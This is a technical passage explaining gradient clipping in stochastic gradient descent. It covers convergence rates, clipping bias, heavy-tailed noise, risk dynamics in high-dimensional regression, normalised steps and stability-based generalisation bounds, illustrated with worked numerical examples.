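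Later work made the theory sharper. Koloskova and colleagues' rate, given above, holds under a version of the condition without second derivatives, which compares gradients at points no more than 1/L₁ apart. It allows a learning rate of 1/(9(L₀ + cL₁)), so a lower threshold permits a higher rate. Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues (2026), in *Descending Everest, Part I*, asked how well any method that sees only exact gradients can do when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. If training starts at distance D from the minimum, the best possible number of gradient computations is about

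√(L₀D²/ε) + L₁D

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is now the target for the excess loss. The L₁D term is the cost of getting through the region of large gradients, and it is surprisingly low. With L₀ = L₁ = 1 and D = 20, the starting loss can exceed the minimum by about 485 million, yet the cost of this phase grows only in proportion to 20. The optimal method is more elaborate than clipped gradient descent, but it uses steps of the form g/(4(L₀ + L₁‖g‖)), which can't be longer than 1/(4L₁) however large the gradient is.

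### Averaging clipped gradients

The average of clipped sampled gradients generally differs from the clipped average of the same gradients. The clipping bias is the difference between the expected clipped gradient and the true gradient. Shortening a gradient counts as bias under this definition but does no lasting harm. The bias matters most where the true gradient is zero, because it pushes the parameters away from that point.

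Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example with one parameter w and three training examples, whose losses are ½(w + 3)², ½(w + 3)² and ½(w − 9)². The average gradient is w − 1, so the training loss is lowest at w = 1, where the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Per-example clipping with a threshold of c = 1 changes these to 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3, so training decreases w and moves it away from the minimum.

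With a small learning rate, per-example clipping settles at w = −2.5. For any w below 8, the clipped gradient of the third example is −1, so the other two must add up to 1 to balance it. Each must therefore equal 0.5, which happens at w = −2.5, even though the true gradient there is −3.5. If training instead averages the three gradients before clipping, the step always points towards w = 1, and training ends there.

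For these losses, training with per-example clipping is the same as unclipped training on the Huber loss, which is quadratic within distance c of an example's centre and linear beyond it. Statisticians use this loss to limit the influence of outliers, and a smaller threshold limits it more. For c up to 8, training settles at −3 + c/2, so a tiny threshold gives nearly the median of the three centres, −3, and a threshold of 8 gives their mean, 1.

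The clipped answer, w = −2.5, is worse than w = 1 on the training objective, with a training loss of about 22.1 rather than 16. But if the 9 is a recording error and all new data have the centre −3, the clipped answer is far better, with a loss on new data of only 0.125 rather than 8. If the 9 is genuine and a third of new examples resemble it, the population risk equals the training loss and clipping has made the model worse. The clipped steps are the same in both cases, so whether their bias against the training objective helps or hurts test performance depends on whether the examples with large gradients are mistakes.

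Batch clipping falls between the two extremes. The table shows where training settles in the same example, with c = 1, a small learning rate, and batches drawn at random with replacement (own calculation).

| Batch | Batch clipping | Per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 examples | 2.25 | −2.5 |
| 3 examples | 0.92 | −2.5 |
| 10 examples | 0.98 | −2.5 |
| The whole training set | 1 | −2.5 |

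With two examples per batch, training ends up on the other side of the true minimum. The average centre of the batch is −3 or 3 with probability 4/9 each, and 9 with probability 1/9. At w = 1 the clipped gradients are 1, −1 and −1, and their expected value of −1/9 pushes w to the right. Changing the batch size can therefore flip the direction of the bias. The bias fades as batches grow, because a large batch gives nearly the true gradient. With per-example clipping, larger batches don't reduce the bias, because averaging more clipped gradients reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

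### Symmetric noise and moving thresholds

The example depends on lopsided gradients, with two moderate ones on one side and a large one on the other. Chen and colleagues proved that if the errors in sampled gradients are symmetric, meaning each error is as likely as its exact opposite, the expected clipped gradient has a positive component along the true gradient, provided that errors smaller than c/4 occur with some probability.

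The proviso matters, as another of their examples shows. With two training examples centred at −3 and 3 and c = 1, the errors are symmetric and the true minimum is 0. But for any w between −2 and 2, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1 and cancel out, so training can stop anywhere in this range. The errors here always have size 3, so none is smaller than c/4 and the guarantee does not rule this out.

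Chen and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy on two real data sets and projected the gradients onto random two-dimensional planes. The gradients were asymmetric at the start but soon became roughly symmetric, which may be why such training works with low thresholds. Two-dimensional projections can hide asymmetry in other dimensions, so this evidence is suggestive at best. For asymmetric gradients, they proposed adding random noise to each gradient before clipping, which reduces the bias but makes the steps noisier.

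Clipping can still make training converge to the wrong point when the threshold is chosen automatically. Some methods set the threshold to a quantile of the gradient norms, such as the median, so that it follows the gradients as they shrink. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the sampled gradient is w + r or w with equal probability, for some r > 0, so the true minimum is −r/2. When w is positive, the method uses the smaller gradient, w, as the threshold and clips w + r to w. Every step is then the same as if the minimum were at 0, so training that starts above 0 converges to 0, where the true gradient is still r/2.

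### How much error remains

Koloskova and colleagues measured the worst case. They assumed only that the sampled gradients have variance at most σ² around the true gradient, without symmetry or any limit on individual errors. Their upper bound on the smallest expected gradient norm that clipped SGD reaches in T steps is a constant times

min(σ, σ²/c) + σ√(η(L₀ + cL₁)) + √(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTc)

With a low enough learning rate and enough steps, the last three terms become arbitrarily small. The first term comes from the clipping bias and remains, but a higher threshold makes it smaller.

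They also proved that no better analysis could remove it. For any threshold c up to 2σ, there is a loss on which clipped SGD comes to rest only at points where the true gradient norm is at least σ/12. For any higher threshold, there is a loss on which clipped SGD can come to rest at a point where the norm is at least σ²/(6c). These lower bounds match the first term of the upper bound up to constants.

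The construction works like the three-point example. The sampled gradient is w + a with a small probability p and w otherwise. At w = −pc/(1 − p), clipping reduces the rare gradient to c, and the two gradients cancel on average. The true gradient there is p(a − c/(1 − p)), which is positive if a is large enough. With σ = 1, c = 5 and a = 10, the rare gradient occurs about 1% of the time and the true gradient is about 0.05. With c = 10 and a = 20, it is about 0.025.

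Here a grows with the threshold, so the theorem means that no single threshold works for every loss with a given variance. For one loss whose errors have a maximum size, a high enough threshold removes the bias completely, as c = 8 does for the three points. In that example σ is about 5.7, so the leftover gradient of 3.5 at c = 1 is about 0.6σ, well above the guaranteed minimum of σ/12.

Raising the threshold reduces the clipping bias less when the noise has heavier tails. In *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026) considered noise that may have infinite variance and has a tail index α between 1 and 2, where a lower α means that extreme errors are more common. When the true gradient norm is at most c/2, the clipping bias is at most a constant times σ^α/c^(α−1), where σ now measures the scale of the noise. For α = 2 this is σ²/c again, so doubling the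 threshold halves the bound. For α = 1.5, doubling the threshold lowers it by only 29%. Nekrasova and colleagues proved that an error of this kind is unavoidable with a fixed threshold, but that it goes to zero as the run length T grows if the threshold is set in proportion to T^(1/α).

A fixed threshold can therefore help in a short run and hurt in a long one. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) found this in a click-prediction experiment, using a fixed threshold chosen on separate runs. Clipping reduced the error in the worst runs at an intermediate length, but unclipped SGD did better at a greater length. They also proved that, on a one-parameter quadratic loss with normally distributed noise, every fixed threshold makes the average of the SGD iterates less precise in the long run. Because the noise is symmetric, clipping doesn't shift the answer. It reduces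 the noise, but it also weakens the pull back towards the minimum, and here the weaker pull has the larger effect.

### Models that can fit every example

All these lower limits rely on examples whose gradients still differ at the minimum. In the three-point example, no value of w fits both −3 and 9. A large network may be able to fit every training example exactly, in which case each example's gradient is zero at the minimum and clipping has no effect there.

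Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, turned this into a theorem. Their assumption, the strong growth condition, is that for some constant ρ

E‖gᵢ‖² ≤ ρ‖∇f‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient of a random example and ∇f is the true gradient. As the true gradient shrinks, the individual ones must shrink with it. Under this condition and (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, batch clipping with at least 72(ρ − 1) examples per batch has no leftover error. For any threshold, its gradient norm goes to zero as fast as with exact gradients, up to constants.

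A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy. The condition implies that one example's gradient has variance at most (ρ − 1)‖∇f‖², and averaging B such gradients divides this bound by B. With B = 72(ρ − 1), the typical error of the batch gradient is at most ‖∇f‖/√72, about 12% of the true gradient's norm. The batch gradient then nearly always points in almost the same direction as the true gradient, and clipping only shortens it.

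If the model can't fit every example, the bound has an extra term of about σ/√B + σ²/(cB), where σ measures the noise that remains at the minimum. Lobanov and Koloskova present this as an improvement on the 2023 result, in which the leftover error did not depend on the batch size. But much of the difference comes from the clipping rule. The earlier mini-batch analysis was about per-example clipping, for which the leftover error doesn't shrink with the batch size, as the column of −2.5s in the table illustrates.

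They tested the idea by training ResNet-18, an image classifier with over 11 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Their estimates of ρ during training reached 106, so they used a batch size of 128 to exceed it. With tuned settings, clipped SGD and normalised SGD both outperformed plain SGD. However, for ρ = 106 the theorem requires a batch of about 7,600, around 60 times what they used, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem under its own assumptions. The result suggests that the theorem's constant of 72 is very pessimistic, or that something else explains the advantage.

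The bias disappears if the three-point model gets a separate parameter for the third example, so that it can output −3 for the first two and 9 for the third. The strong growth condition then holds with ρ = 3, and the theorem applies to batches of 144 or more. Clipped training fits all three examples, including the 9. Per-example clipping reaches the same fit, because the examples no longer compete for the same parameter. If the 9 is an error, the model has memorised it. Any protection from clipping would then have to come from the path of training, for example from stopping before the slow, clipped steps have fitted the outlier.

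## What clipping does to the risk over a whole run

Clipping makes steps less noisy but weakens the pull towards the minimum, and for most models nobody can calculate which effect is larger over a whole run. Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this calculation in *To Clip or Not to Clip* for linear regression with many parameters, where training uses each example only once.

### Linear regression with fresh examples

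In their model, an example has a vector x of d input features and a label

y = ⟨x, w*⟩ + ε

where w* holds the parameters that generated the data, ⟨x, w*⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by those parameters, and ε is random noise in the label, with variance σ². SGD tries to recover w* by lowering the loss ½(⟨x, w⟩ − y)², and each step uses one new example. In the simplest case, the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution.

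The gradient is r·x, where the residual r is the prediction minus the label. When d is large, the norm of x is very close to √d, so the gradient's norm is about |r|√d. Clipping the gradient at a norm of c√d is therefore almost the same as limiting the residual to the range from −c to c. This is why Marshall and colleagues write the threshold as c√d and the learning rate as η/d. With d = 1,000 parameters, c = 2 and η = 0.2, the threshold is about 63 and the learning rate is 0.0002.

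The population risk is R + σ²/2, where R = ½‖w − w*‖². No model can predict the label noise, so R is the only part that training can reduce. Two factors describe what clipping does to it:

μ = ‖E[clip(r)x]‖ / ‖E[r x]‖

ν = E[clip(r)²] / E[r²]

The factor μ is the share of the average pull towards w* that remains after clipping, and ν is the share of the mean squared gradient that remains. Without clipping, both are 1. For normally distributed inputs, μ is the probability that an example's gradient is below the threshold. A clipped example's gradient has the same size however large the prediction error is, so small changes in w don't affect it.

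If one unit of time t stands for d steps, the risk follows the equation

dR/dt = −2ημR + η²ν(R + σ²/2)

The first term is the progress towards w*, which slows as R shrinks. The second comes from noise. The random part of each step adds to the squared distance from w* in proportion to the squared length of the step, which is why η appears squared and why ν multiplies R + σ²/2, half the mean squared residual. The noise term doesn't vanish when R reaches zero, so with a fixed learning rate R levels off above zero.

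The equation describes the limit where the number of parameters, d, is very large. For finite d and label noise without heavy tails, Marshall and colleagues proved that the equation's error shrinks roughly as 1/√d. If the features are correlated, d equations replace the single one, and the relevant dimension is the sum of the features' variances divided by the largest variance in any direction, which can be much smaller than d.

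### A stability test and a speed test

The risk falls only while the first term outweighs the second, which requires

η < (μ/ν) · 2R/(R + σ²/2)

Clipping therefore allows a larger learning rate whenever μ/ν is above 1. With normal inputs, a low enough threshold always meets this condition, because μ shrinks in proportion to c and ν in proportion to c². But a low threshold also shortens every step, and the larger learning rate may only restore the original length.

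A fairer comparison gives both methods their best learning rate. Minimising the right-hand side of the risk equation over η gives

dR/dt = −(μ²/ν) · R²/(R + σ²/2)

so clipping changes the speed of descent by the factor μ²/ν, and it lowers the risk faster only if this factor exceeds 1. Since μ is at most 1, any threshold that passes this speed test also passes the stability test.

The speed test applies to correlated features too. If a clipped run uses the learning-rate schedule of an unclipped run divided by μ, the pull towards w* is the same in both, and clipping multiplies the noise term by ν/μ². The clipped run therefore ends with a lower risk if it passes the test at some point and never fails it. If no threshold ever passes, unclipped SGD can match or beat any clipped run by using that run's learning rate multiplied by μ.

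When the inputs and the label noise are both normal, no threshold passes the speed test. As the threshold goes to zero, μ²/ν falls to 2/π, or about 0.64, which is also the efficiency of the median relative to the mean for estimating the centre of normal data. The squared loss already weights normal errors optimally, so limiting the large ones only loses information. Suvorikova and colleagues likewise found that every fixed threshold hurts averaged SGD on a quadratic with normal noise.

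Clipping behaves differently when label errors are rare and large. Suppose the label is exact with probability 1 − p and otherwise off by λ in either direction. When R is close to zero, any threshold c below λ gives μ = 1 − p and ν = c²/λ², so clipping passes the speed test if c < (1 − p)λ. If c is between √(1 − p)·λ and λ, however, μ/ν is below 1 and clipping makes training less stable. Such a threshold only slightly shortens the gradients from wrong labels, but it stops those examples from contributing to the pull towards w*.

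### A worked run

Suppose that 10% of labels are off by 10, up or down, and the rest are exact, so the noise variance is 10. Training starts at R = 0.5, where the prediction typically misses the true value by about 1. The table gives the factors at the start of training, and its last column shows the speed test for normal label noise with the same variance (own calculation).

| Threshold c | μ | ν | μ/ν | μ²/ν | μ²/ν, normal noise |
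|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At c = 2, clipping affects about 5% of the correctly labelled examples and nearly all the mislabelled ones. It removes 89% of the mean squared gradient but only 14% of the useful pull.

Unclipped SGD lowers the risk at this point only if η is below 0.18. At η = 0.2 its risk rises from 0.5 and levels off at 0.56. With a threshold of 2 and the same learning rate, R falls to 0.025, and it reaches 0.05 after about 9d examples. Unclipped SGD can get there too if its learning rate falls over time, but even with the best possible schedule it needs

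ln(0.5/0.05) + 5(1/0.05 − 1/0.5) ≈ 92

units of time, or 92d examples. For a model with 1,000 parameters, that is about 92,000 examples instead of 9,100.

With normal noise of the same variance, SGD clipped at a threshold of 2 needs about 112d examples to reach a risk of 0.05, even with its best learning rates, while unclipped SGD again needs 92d.

Each example is new when training reaches it, so its expected gradient is the gradient of the population risk. The tenfold saving is therefore a gain on new data, but it comes from faster descent and isn't evidence about the generalisation gap. The equation doesn't track the training loss or include the repeated passes over the data that let a model memorise wrong labels, so it can't show whether clipping reduces overfitting.

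### Checks on real data

Marshall and colleagues tested the equations on two data sets that don't exactly satisfy the equations' assumptions. They turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem, with birds, cats and dogs in one class and trucks, ships and planes in the other. They used Wikitext2, a collection of text, for predicting the next token, and used GPT-2 to turn the text into numbers. In both cases they passed the inputs through a fixed layer of random weights and trained only a linear model on top.

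To apply the theory, they solved each regression problem with standard software and treated the remaining errors as label noise. They modelled this noise with a normal distribution for CIFAR-10 and a mixture of three normal distributions for Wikitext2. The predicted risk curves closely matched those of clipped SGD over 50 runs. This match supports the equations for linear models on realistic inputs, but the researchers estimated the noise from the same data sets, so they could not have predicted the curves before seeing the data.

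The best threshold depends on R and on the noise, which are both unknown during training. Marshall and colleagues suggest setting c in proportion to √(2R + σ²), the typical size of a residual, which leaves one constant to tune. In simulations with rare label errors, this threshold did about as well as the theoretically optimal schedule, and they report that it also worked on Wikitext2.

Evidence for neural networks is much thinner. Marshall and colleagues estimated μ and ν while training two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without clipping. For ResNet18, μ²/ν was above 1 at the lower thresholds, which suggests that clipping would help. For ViT, a vision transformer, it stayed at or below 1. This is a little surprising. *Why are adaptive methods good for attention models?* (2020) found nearly normal gradient noise in ResNets trained on ImageNet images and heavy tails in BERT, a transformer language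 model. The data sets differ, and the estimates equate μ with the share of unclipped gradients, which is exact only for normal inputs. Marshall and colleagues did not train the two networks with clipping to test the prediction.

Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, applied similar equations to differentially private training, again with a single pass over the data. Private training adds noise in proportion to the threshold, so lowering the threshold also reduces the noise. They found that thresholds below the typical gradient norm can improve the test risk, and that with a suitable learning-rate schedule the method achieves the best possible rate, up to constants, when the features are not too strongly correlated.

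### Heavy-tailed noise

The wrong labels in the worked run were off by at most 10, but heavy-tailed noise has no maximum. If the chance of an error larger than u falls like u^(−α), the variance is infinite for any tail index α up to 2. Marshall and colleagues simulated an extreme case, Cauchy noise, which has α = 1 and no well-defined mean. Clipped SGD followed the predicted curve, while unclipped SGD did not converge.

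*Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2025) repeats a short calculation often used to show how plain SGD fails when α is between 1 and 2. If the loss is ½w² and SGD starts at the minimum, w = 0, the first gradient is pure noise ξ. One step then moves w to −ηξ, and the expected loss becomes ½η²E[ξ²], which is infinite for any fixed η.

Fatkhullin and colleagues call this example fairly artificial, and they are right that an infinite average is a poor guide to a typical run. If α = 1.5, the largest of T errors is around T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a run of a million steps. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, that one error moves w by 1,000, whereas clipping at c = 1 limits the move to 0.1. But if the learning rate at step t is 1/t, the final w is minus the average of all the errors, and the largest one contributes about 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01. Plain SGD therefore converges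 in a typical run, but its error shrinks as T^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual T^(−1/2) for noise with finite variance.

Fatkhullin and colleagues proved that, on two kinds of loss, plain SGD with a suitable learning rate has the best worst-case convergence rate that any method using sampled gradients can achieve. The first kind is convex losses with parameters confined to a bounded region, and the second is strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. The strongly convex result doesn't require knowing α. For that result, they measure the error by an average that stays finite when the variance is infinite.

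Plain SGD falls short on reliability because a single huge error can ruin a run, and the only protection is a much longer run. Fatkhullin and colleagues' lower limit implies that, for α = 1.5, making failure ten times less likely takes nearly 100 times as many examples. Finite variance doesn't fully solve this. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) describes a strongly convex problem with finite variance on which the number of SGD steps grows as 1/√δ, where δ is the probability of missing the target. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% then takes ten times as many steps. With clipping, the number of steps grows only with a power of log(1/δ), and log(1/δ) only doubles in this example.

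Plain SGD is also slower on non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that for α = 1.5, halving the target gradient norm takes 64 times as many examples with plain SGD and 32 times as many with clipping or normalised steps. For α = 1.2, the figures are 4,096 and 256. For finite variance (α = 2), both figures are 16.

Because of the clipping bias, these guarantees usually need a threshold that rises with the length of the run. For smooth convex losses, Nekrasova and colleagues prove that clipped SGD reaches an error of order T^(−(α−1)/α) with high probability. For α = 1.5 this is T^(−1/3), the same rate as plain SGD in the typical run, so here clipping improves reliability but not speed. Their theorem covers noise that earlier ones excluded, such as Pareto noise, whose tail falls exactly like u^(−α). It also lets the noise grow with the gradient.

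Suvorikova and colleagues show that clipping's reliability advantage can stop mattering when the noise has a finite moment of order higher than two. If the fourth moment is finite, for instance, the part of the error bound from rare large gradients falls as T^(−3/4), while the ordinary part falls as T^(−1/2). For a fixed failure probability, the ordinary part therefore dominates once the run is long enough, and clipping need not reduce it. They also point out that combining several independent runs of SGD could provide reliability without clipping.

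Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, found that clipped SGD does better than older theory suggests when the noise is spread over many directions. The effective dimension measures this spread by comparing the total size of the noise with its largest size in any single direction. When α = 1.5, an effective dimension of a million lowers the bound on the expected error by a factor of 10. The new bound is below the lower limits in earlier papers, which ignored the spread of the noise, and Liu proves new lower limits that match the improved rate.

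It is unclear how far these results apply to neural networks. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether gradient noise follows a power law. For any given parameters, a finite training set has finitely many gradients, so their variance is always finite. The variance can be infinite only when each example is newly drawn from the population. For ordinary training, infinite variance is an idealisation of a variance too large to give useful bounds, and the theorems then describe convergence on the training loss, not the population risk.

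### Normalised steps instead of a threshold

The theory for non-convex losses usually has a clipping threshold that grows during training, so that clipping becomes rarer. Setting this threshold requires knowing α and the scale of the noise. Engineers tend to use a small constant instead, such as 0.25. In *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024) asked whether normalised SGD could remove the need for a threshold.

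The argument depends on the angle between the sampled gradient and the true one. A normalised step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the norm of the true gradient times the cosine of that angle. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the effect of any single gradient on the loss is bounded, however large the gradient is. Standard inequalities for bounded random quantities then give a guarantee without clipping, with a bound that grows only with log(1/δ).

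The angle still has to be good on average, and one example per step doesn't ensure this. With heavy noise, normalised SGD on single examples stalls at a distance from the minimum that depends on the noise, much as per-example clipping with a low threshold does. Hübler and colleagues therefore use mini-batches that grow with the length of the run. If they know α, the noise scale and two other properties of the problem, they can choose a batch size and learning rate that need only the theoretically smallest number of examples, up to constants. Nobile and Grohs note that earlier guarantees for clipped SGD required more examples than this.

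Without that knowledge, the method still converges, but more slowly. For α = 1.5, halving the target gradient norm takes 64 times as many examples, as it does for plain SGD, instead of 32. Normalisation removes the clipping threshold, but reaching the best rate still requires tuning.

Normalised SGD can use momentum instead of large batches, and Hübler and colleagues prove that this version converges on average. They couldn't prove that it is as reliable as the large-batch version, and a simulation suggests that it may not be. They ran normalised SGD with and without momentum 100,000 times on a quadratic loss with Pareto noise, for 100 steps each. In the worst runs, the version with momentum strayed much further from its typical result than the version without.

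They also trained a recurrent language model on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, tuning both clipped SGD and normalised SGD. The best threshold for clipped SGD on Penn Treebank was 0.25, as in earlier practice. The share of clipped gradients rose during training until clipping acted at every step, the opposite of the theory's assumption. From then on, clipped SGD was normalised SGD with an extra setting to tune. The two methods reached similar training losses. Hübler and colleagues compared only training losses, so the experiment does not show which method predicts new text better.

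## Stability bounds for clipped training

Marshall and colleagues' equations assume that training uses each example once. Most training uses each example many times, which can create a generalisation gap because the model adapts to its particular training examples. Hardt and colleagues bounded this gap for plain SGD by proving that no single example has much influence on the trained model, and part of their argument can easily incorporate a cap on step length.

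### How stability limits the gap

A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expectation is over the method's random choices, such as the order of the examples. The condition must hold for every training set and every replacement.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected generalisation gap of such a method is at most ε. Let z₁, …, zₙ be a training set and z′ an extra example, all drawn from the same source. Let w be the model trained on the original set and w̃ the model trained after replacing z₁ with z′.

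1. The model w has never seen z′, so its expected loss on z′ is the expected population risk.
2. Because z₁ and z′ come independently from the same source, swapping them changes no expected value. The expected loss of w on z₁ therefore equals the expected loss of w̃ on z′.
3. The same holds for each of the other n − 1 positions, and the average over all n positions is the expected training loss.
4. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between two losses on z′, from models whose training sets differ in one example. Stability limits each difference to ε.

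A model that memorises its data is the worst case. If its loss is 0 on every stored example and 1 on everything else, replacing one example changes the loss on that example from 0 to 1, so ε and the gap are both 1. A model that doesn't depend on its data has an ε of 0 and an expected gap of 0. The theorem bounds only the average gap over training sets and runs, so an individual run can have a larger gap.

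### Two runs that differ in one example

To find ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues imagine two runs whose training sets differ in one example. Each step uses one example, and δₜ is the distance between the two runs' parameters after t steps.

With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw an example that their training sets share. If the loss is convex and smooth with constant β, and the learning rate η is at most 2/β, the step is non-expansive, meaning that it never moves two points further apart. For example, on the loss ½βw², each step multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − ηβ|, which is at most 1 here.

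With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2ηG, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Combining the two cases gives

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − 1/n)·E[δₜ] + (1/n)·(E[δₜ] + 2ηG) = E[δₜ] + 2ηG/n

The runs start together, so after T steps their expected distance is at most (2G/n)·Ση, where Ση is the sum of the learning rates. Two models at distance δ have losses that differ by at most Gδ on any example, which gives the bound

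expected gap ≤ (2G²/n)·Ση

The constant G is used twice, first to limit the length of a step and then to convert a distance between models into a difference in loss.

The stability bound loosens as training continues, unless the loss curves upwards by at least some amount γ in every direction. In that case, each step on an example that both training sets share brings the two runs' weights closer together. For training confined to a bounded region, Hardt and colleagues obtain a bound of 2G²/(γn) for any number of steps, where G is an upper limit on the gradient norm and n is the number of training examples.

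On a non-convex loss, a shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ, and with a fixed learning rate this growth compounds. Hardt and colleagues control it with learning rates of at most a/t at step t, for some constant a. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs, which happens within the first t₀ steps with probability at most t₀/n. By that time the learning rate has usually become small. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is

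ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βa))/(n − 1) · (2aG²)^(1/(βa+1)) · T^(βa/(βa+1))

### Adding the threshold

Per-example clipping limits each run's step to ηc, so on the example that differs the runs move apart by at most 2ηc. If shared steps are still non-expansive after clipping, the expected distance between the runs is at most (2c/n)·Ση and

expected gap ≤ (2cG/n)·Ση

The threshold replaces only one of the two factors of G in the bound, because clipping limits the size of the steps but doesn't change the slope of the loss. If the parameters of two trained models are 0.01 apart, their losses on some example may differ by 0.1 where the slope is 10, or by 10 where the slope is 1,000.

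The table gives an example with n = 50,000, 50,000 steps, G = 10 and a loss for which shared steps are non-expansive (own calculation). The third column is the learning-rate sum times the step limit. This product caps how far a run can move from its start, and for clipped training it is the path budget, c·Ση.

| Training | Learning rate | Furthest possible movement | Distance between the runs | Bound on the gap |
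|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Clipped, c = 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Clipped, c = 1 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 2 |

Clipping lowers the bound tenfold, but it may also slow training because the steps are shorter. Raising the learning rate tenfold to recover the speed brings the bound back to 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1 because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. The bound equals 2G/n times the path budget, so a lower threshold helps only if the learning rates do not rise to compensate. The budget must also be large enough for training to reach a good solution.

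Clipping can appear to lower the bound on how far training can move the weights, even on the way to the same solution, if the bound is calculated using the largest gradient for every step. In the earlier example of getting from w = 100 to w = 1 on the loss ½w² with η = 0.1, the unclipped run takes 44 steps, and using G = 100 for each gives a bound of 440. The clipped run takes 990 steps with c = 1, which gives a bound of only 99. But the unclipped run also moves only 99, because its gradient shrinks along the way. Hardt and colleagues mention that G can vary from step to step, and adding up each unclipped step's own maximum movement also gives about 99.

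Batch clipping gives a weaker stability bound than per-example clipping. With B examples per step, the example that differs appears in at most a fraction B/n of the steps, and each time it changes the clipped average by at most the smaller of 2c and 2G/B. The growth per step is therefore at most 2η/n times the smaller of cB and G. Batch clipping improves on the unclipped bound only if c is below G/B. For B = 128 and G = 10 this threshold is about 0.08, so clipping at c = 1 leaves the bound unchanged (own calculation). Per-example clipping gives 2ηc/n for any batch size.

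### When clipped steps push the runs apart

For non-convex losses, the stability bound still holds under clipping, with cG in place of G². Clipping is a projection that moves any gradient outside the ball of radius c to the closest point of the ball, so it never moves two gradients further apart. If two gradients differ by at most β times the distance between the runs, so do the clipped gradients. A shared step therefore still multiplies that distance by at most 1 + ηβ.

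Clipping lowers the bound by less than it lowers the factor, because the factor is raised to a power below 1. With n and T at 50,000, a = 0.1, G = 10 and β = 10, clipping at c = 1 lowers the bound from 0.040 to 0.013. With β = 100, the bound falls only from 0.54 to 0.44 (own calculation). The learning rates also fall so fast that the clipped model can hardly move, with a path budget of about 1.1.

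The convex bound needs a stronger condition, that shared steps never increase the distance between the two runs. Clipping can break this condition even on a simple quadratic loss. One example is ½(w₁² + 9w₂²), whose curvature is 1 in one direction and 9 in the other, with a learning rate of 0.2. If one run is at (9, 1) and the other at (10, 1.5), they are 1.12 apart. Their gradients are (9, 9) and (10, 13.5), and an unclipped step reduces the distance to 0.89. Clipping at c = 5 changes the gradients to about (3.54, 3.54) and (2.98, 4.02), and the distance rises to 1.18 (own calculation).

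The second run is further from the minimum in both coordinates, but its gradient is steeper in the second coordinate. Clipping fixes the total length of the step, so more of the step goes to the second coordinate and less to the first. The second run therefore moves more slowly along the first coordinate, where it was already behind.

A short calculation shows how general this is. Where the gradient g is longer than c, the clipped gradient changes with w at the rate

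(c/‖g‖)·(I − uuᵀ)·H

where u is the unit vector along g, I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of curvatures, here with 1 and 9 on its diagonal. Two nearby runs cannot move apart only if the symmetric part of this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. When g points at 45 degrees between the axes, the symmetric part, leaving out the factor c/‖g‖, has the rows (0.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 4.5). Its eigenvalues are 5.70 and −0.70. Runs separated along the direction of the negative eigenvalue move apart at every learning rate. With curvatures of 1 and κ, the product of the eigenvalues is −(κ − 1)²/16, so one of them is negative whenever the curvatures differ (own calculation).

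Clipped SGD may still be stable over a whole run, since runs that move apart for a while can come together again once their gradients fall below the threshold. But the proof no longer works. Using the factor 1 + ηβ instead does not fix it, because with β = 9 and η = 0.01 this factor allows the distance between runs to grow by 9% at every step for 50,000 steps.

### Losses for which the convex bound survives

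The failure can occur only if the gradient can change direction. In a generalised linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, the loss on an example with features x depends on the parameters only through the weighted sum ⟨x, w⟩. The gradient on that example is therefore always a multiple of x, and clipping changes only the multiplier. For a convex loss, the multiplier never falls as ⟨x, w⟩ rises, and this is still true after clipping caps it at both ends.

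*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this fact to prove that the clipped gradient is the exact gradient of another convex loss. For linear regression this is the Huber loss, as in the three-point example, and *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) shows that each example has its own threshold, c/‖x‖. With c = 1, clipping starts when the prediction is off by more than 0.5 for an example with ‖x‖ = 2, and by more than 0.1 for one with ‖x‖ = 10. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) shows that the new loss is at least as smooth as the original, so the learning-rate limit of 2/β still applies. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) proves directly that clipped steps on smooth losses of this type do not move two points farther apart.

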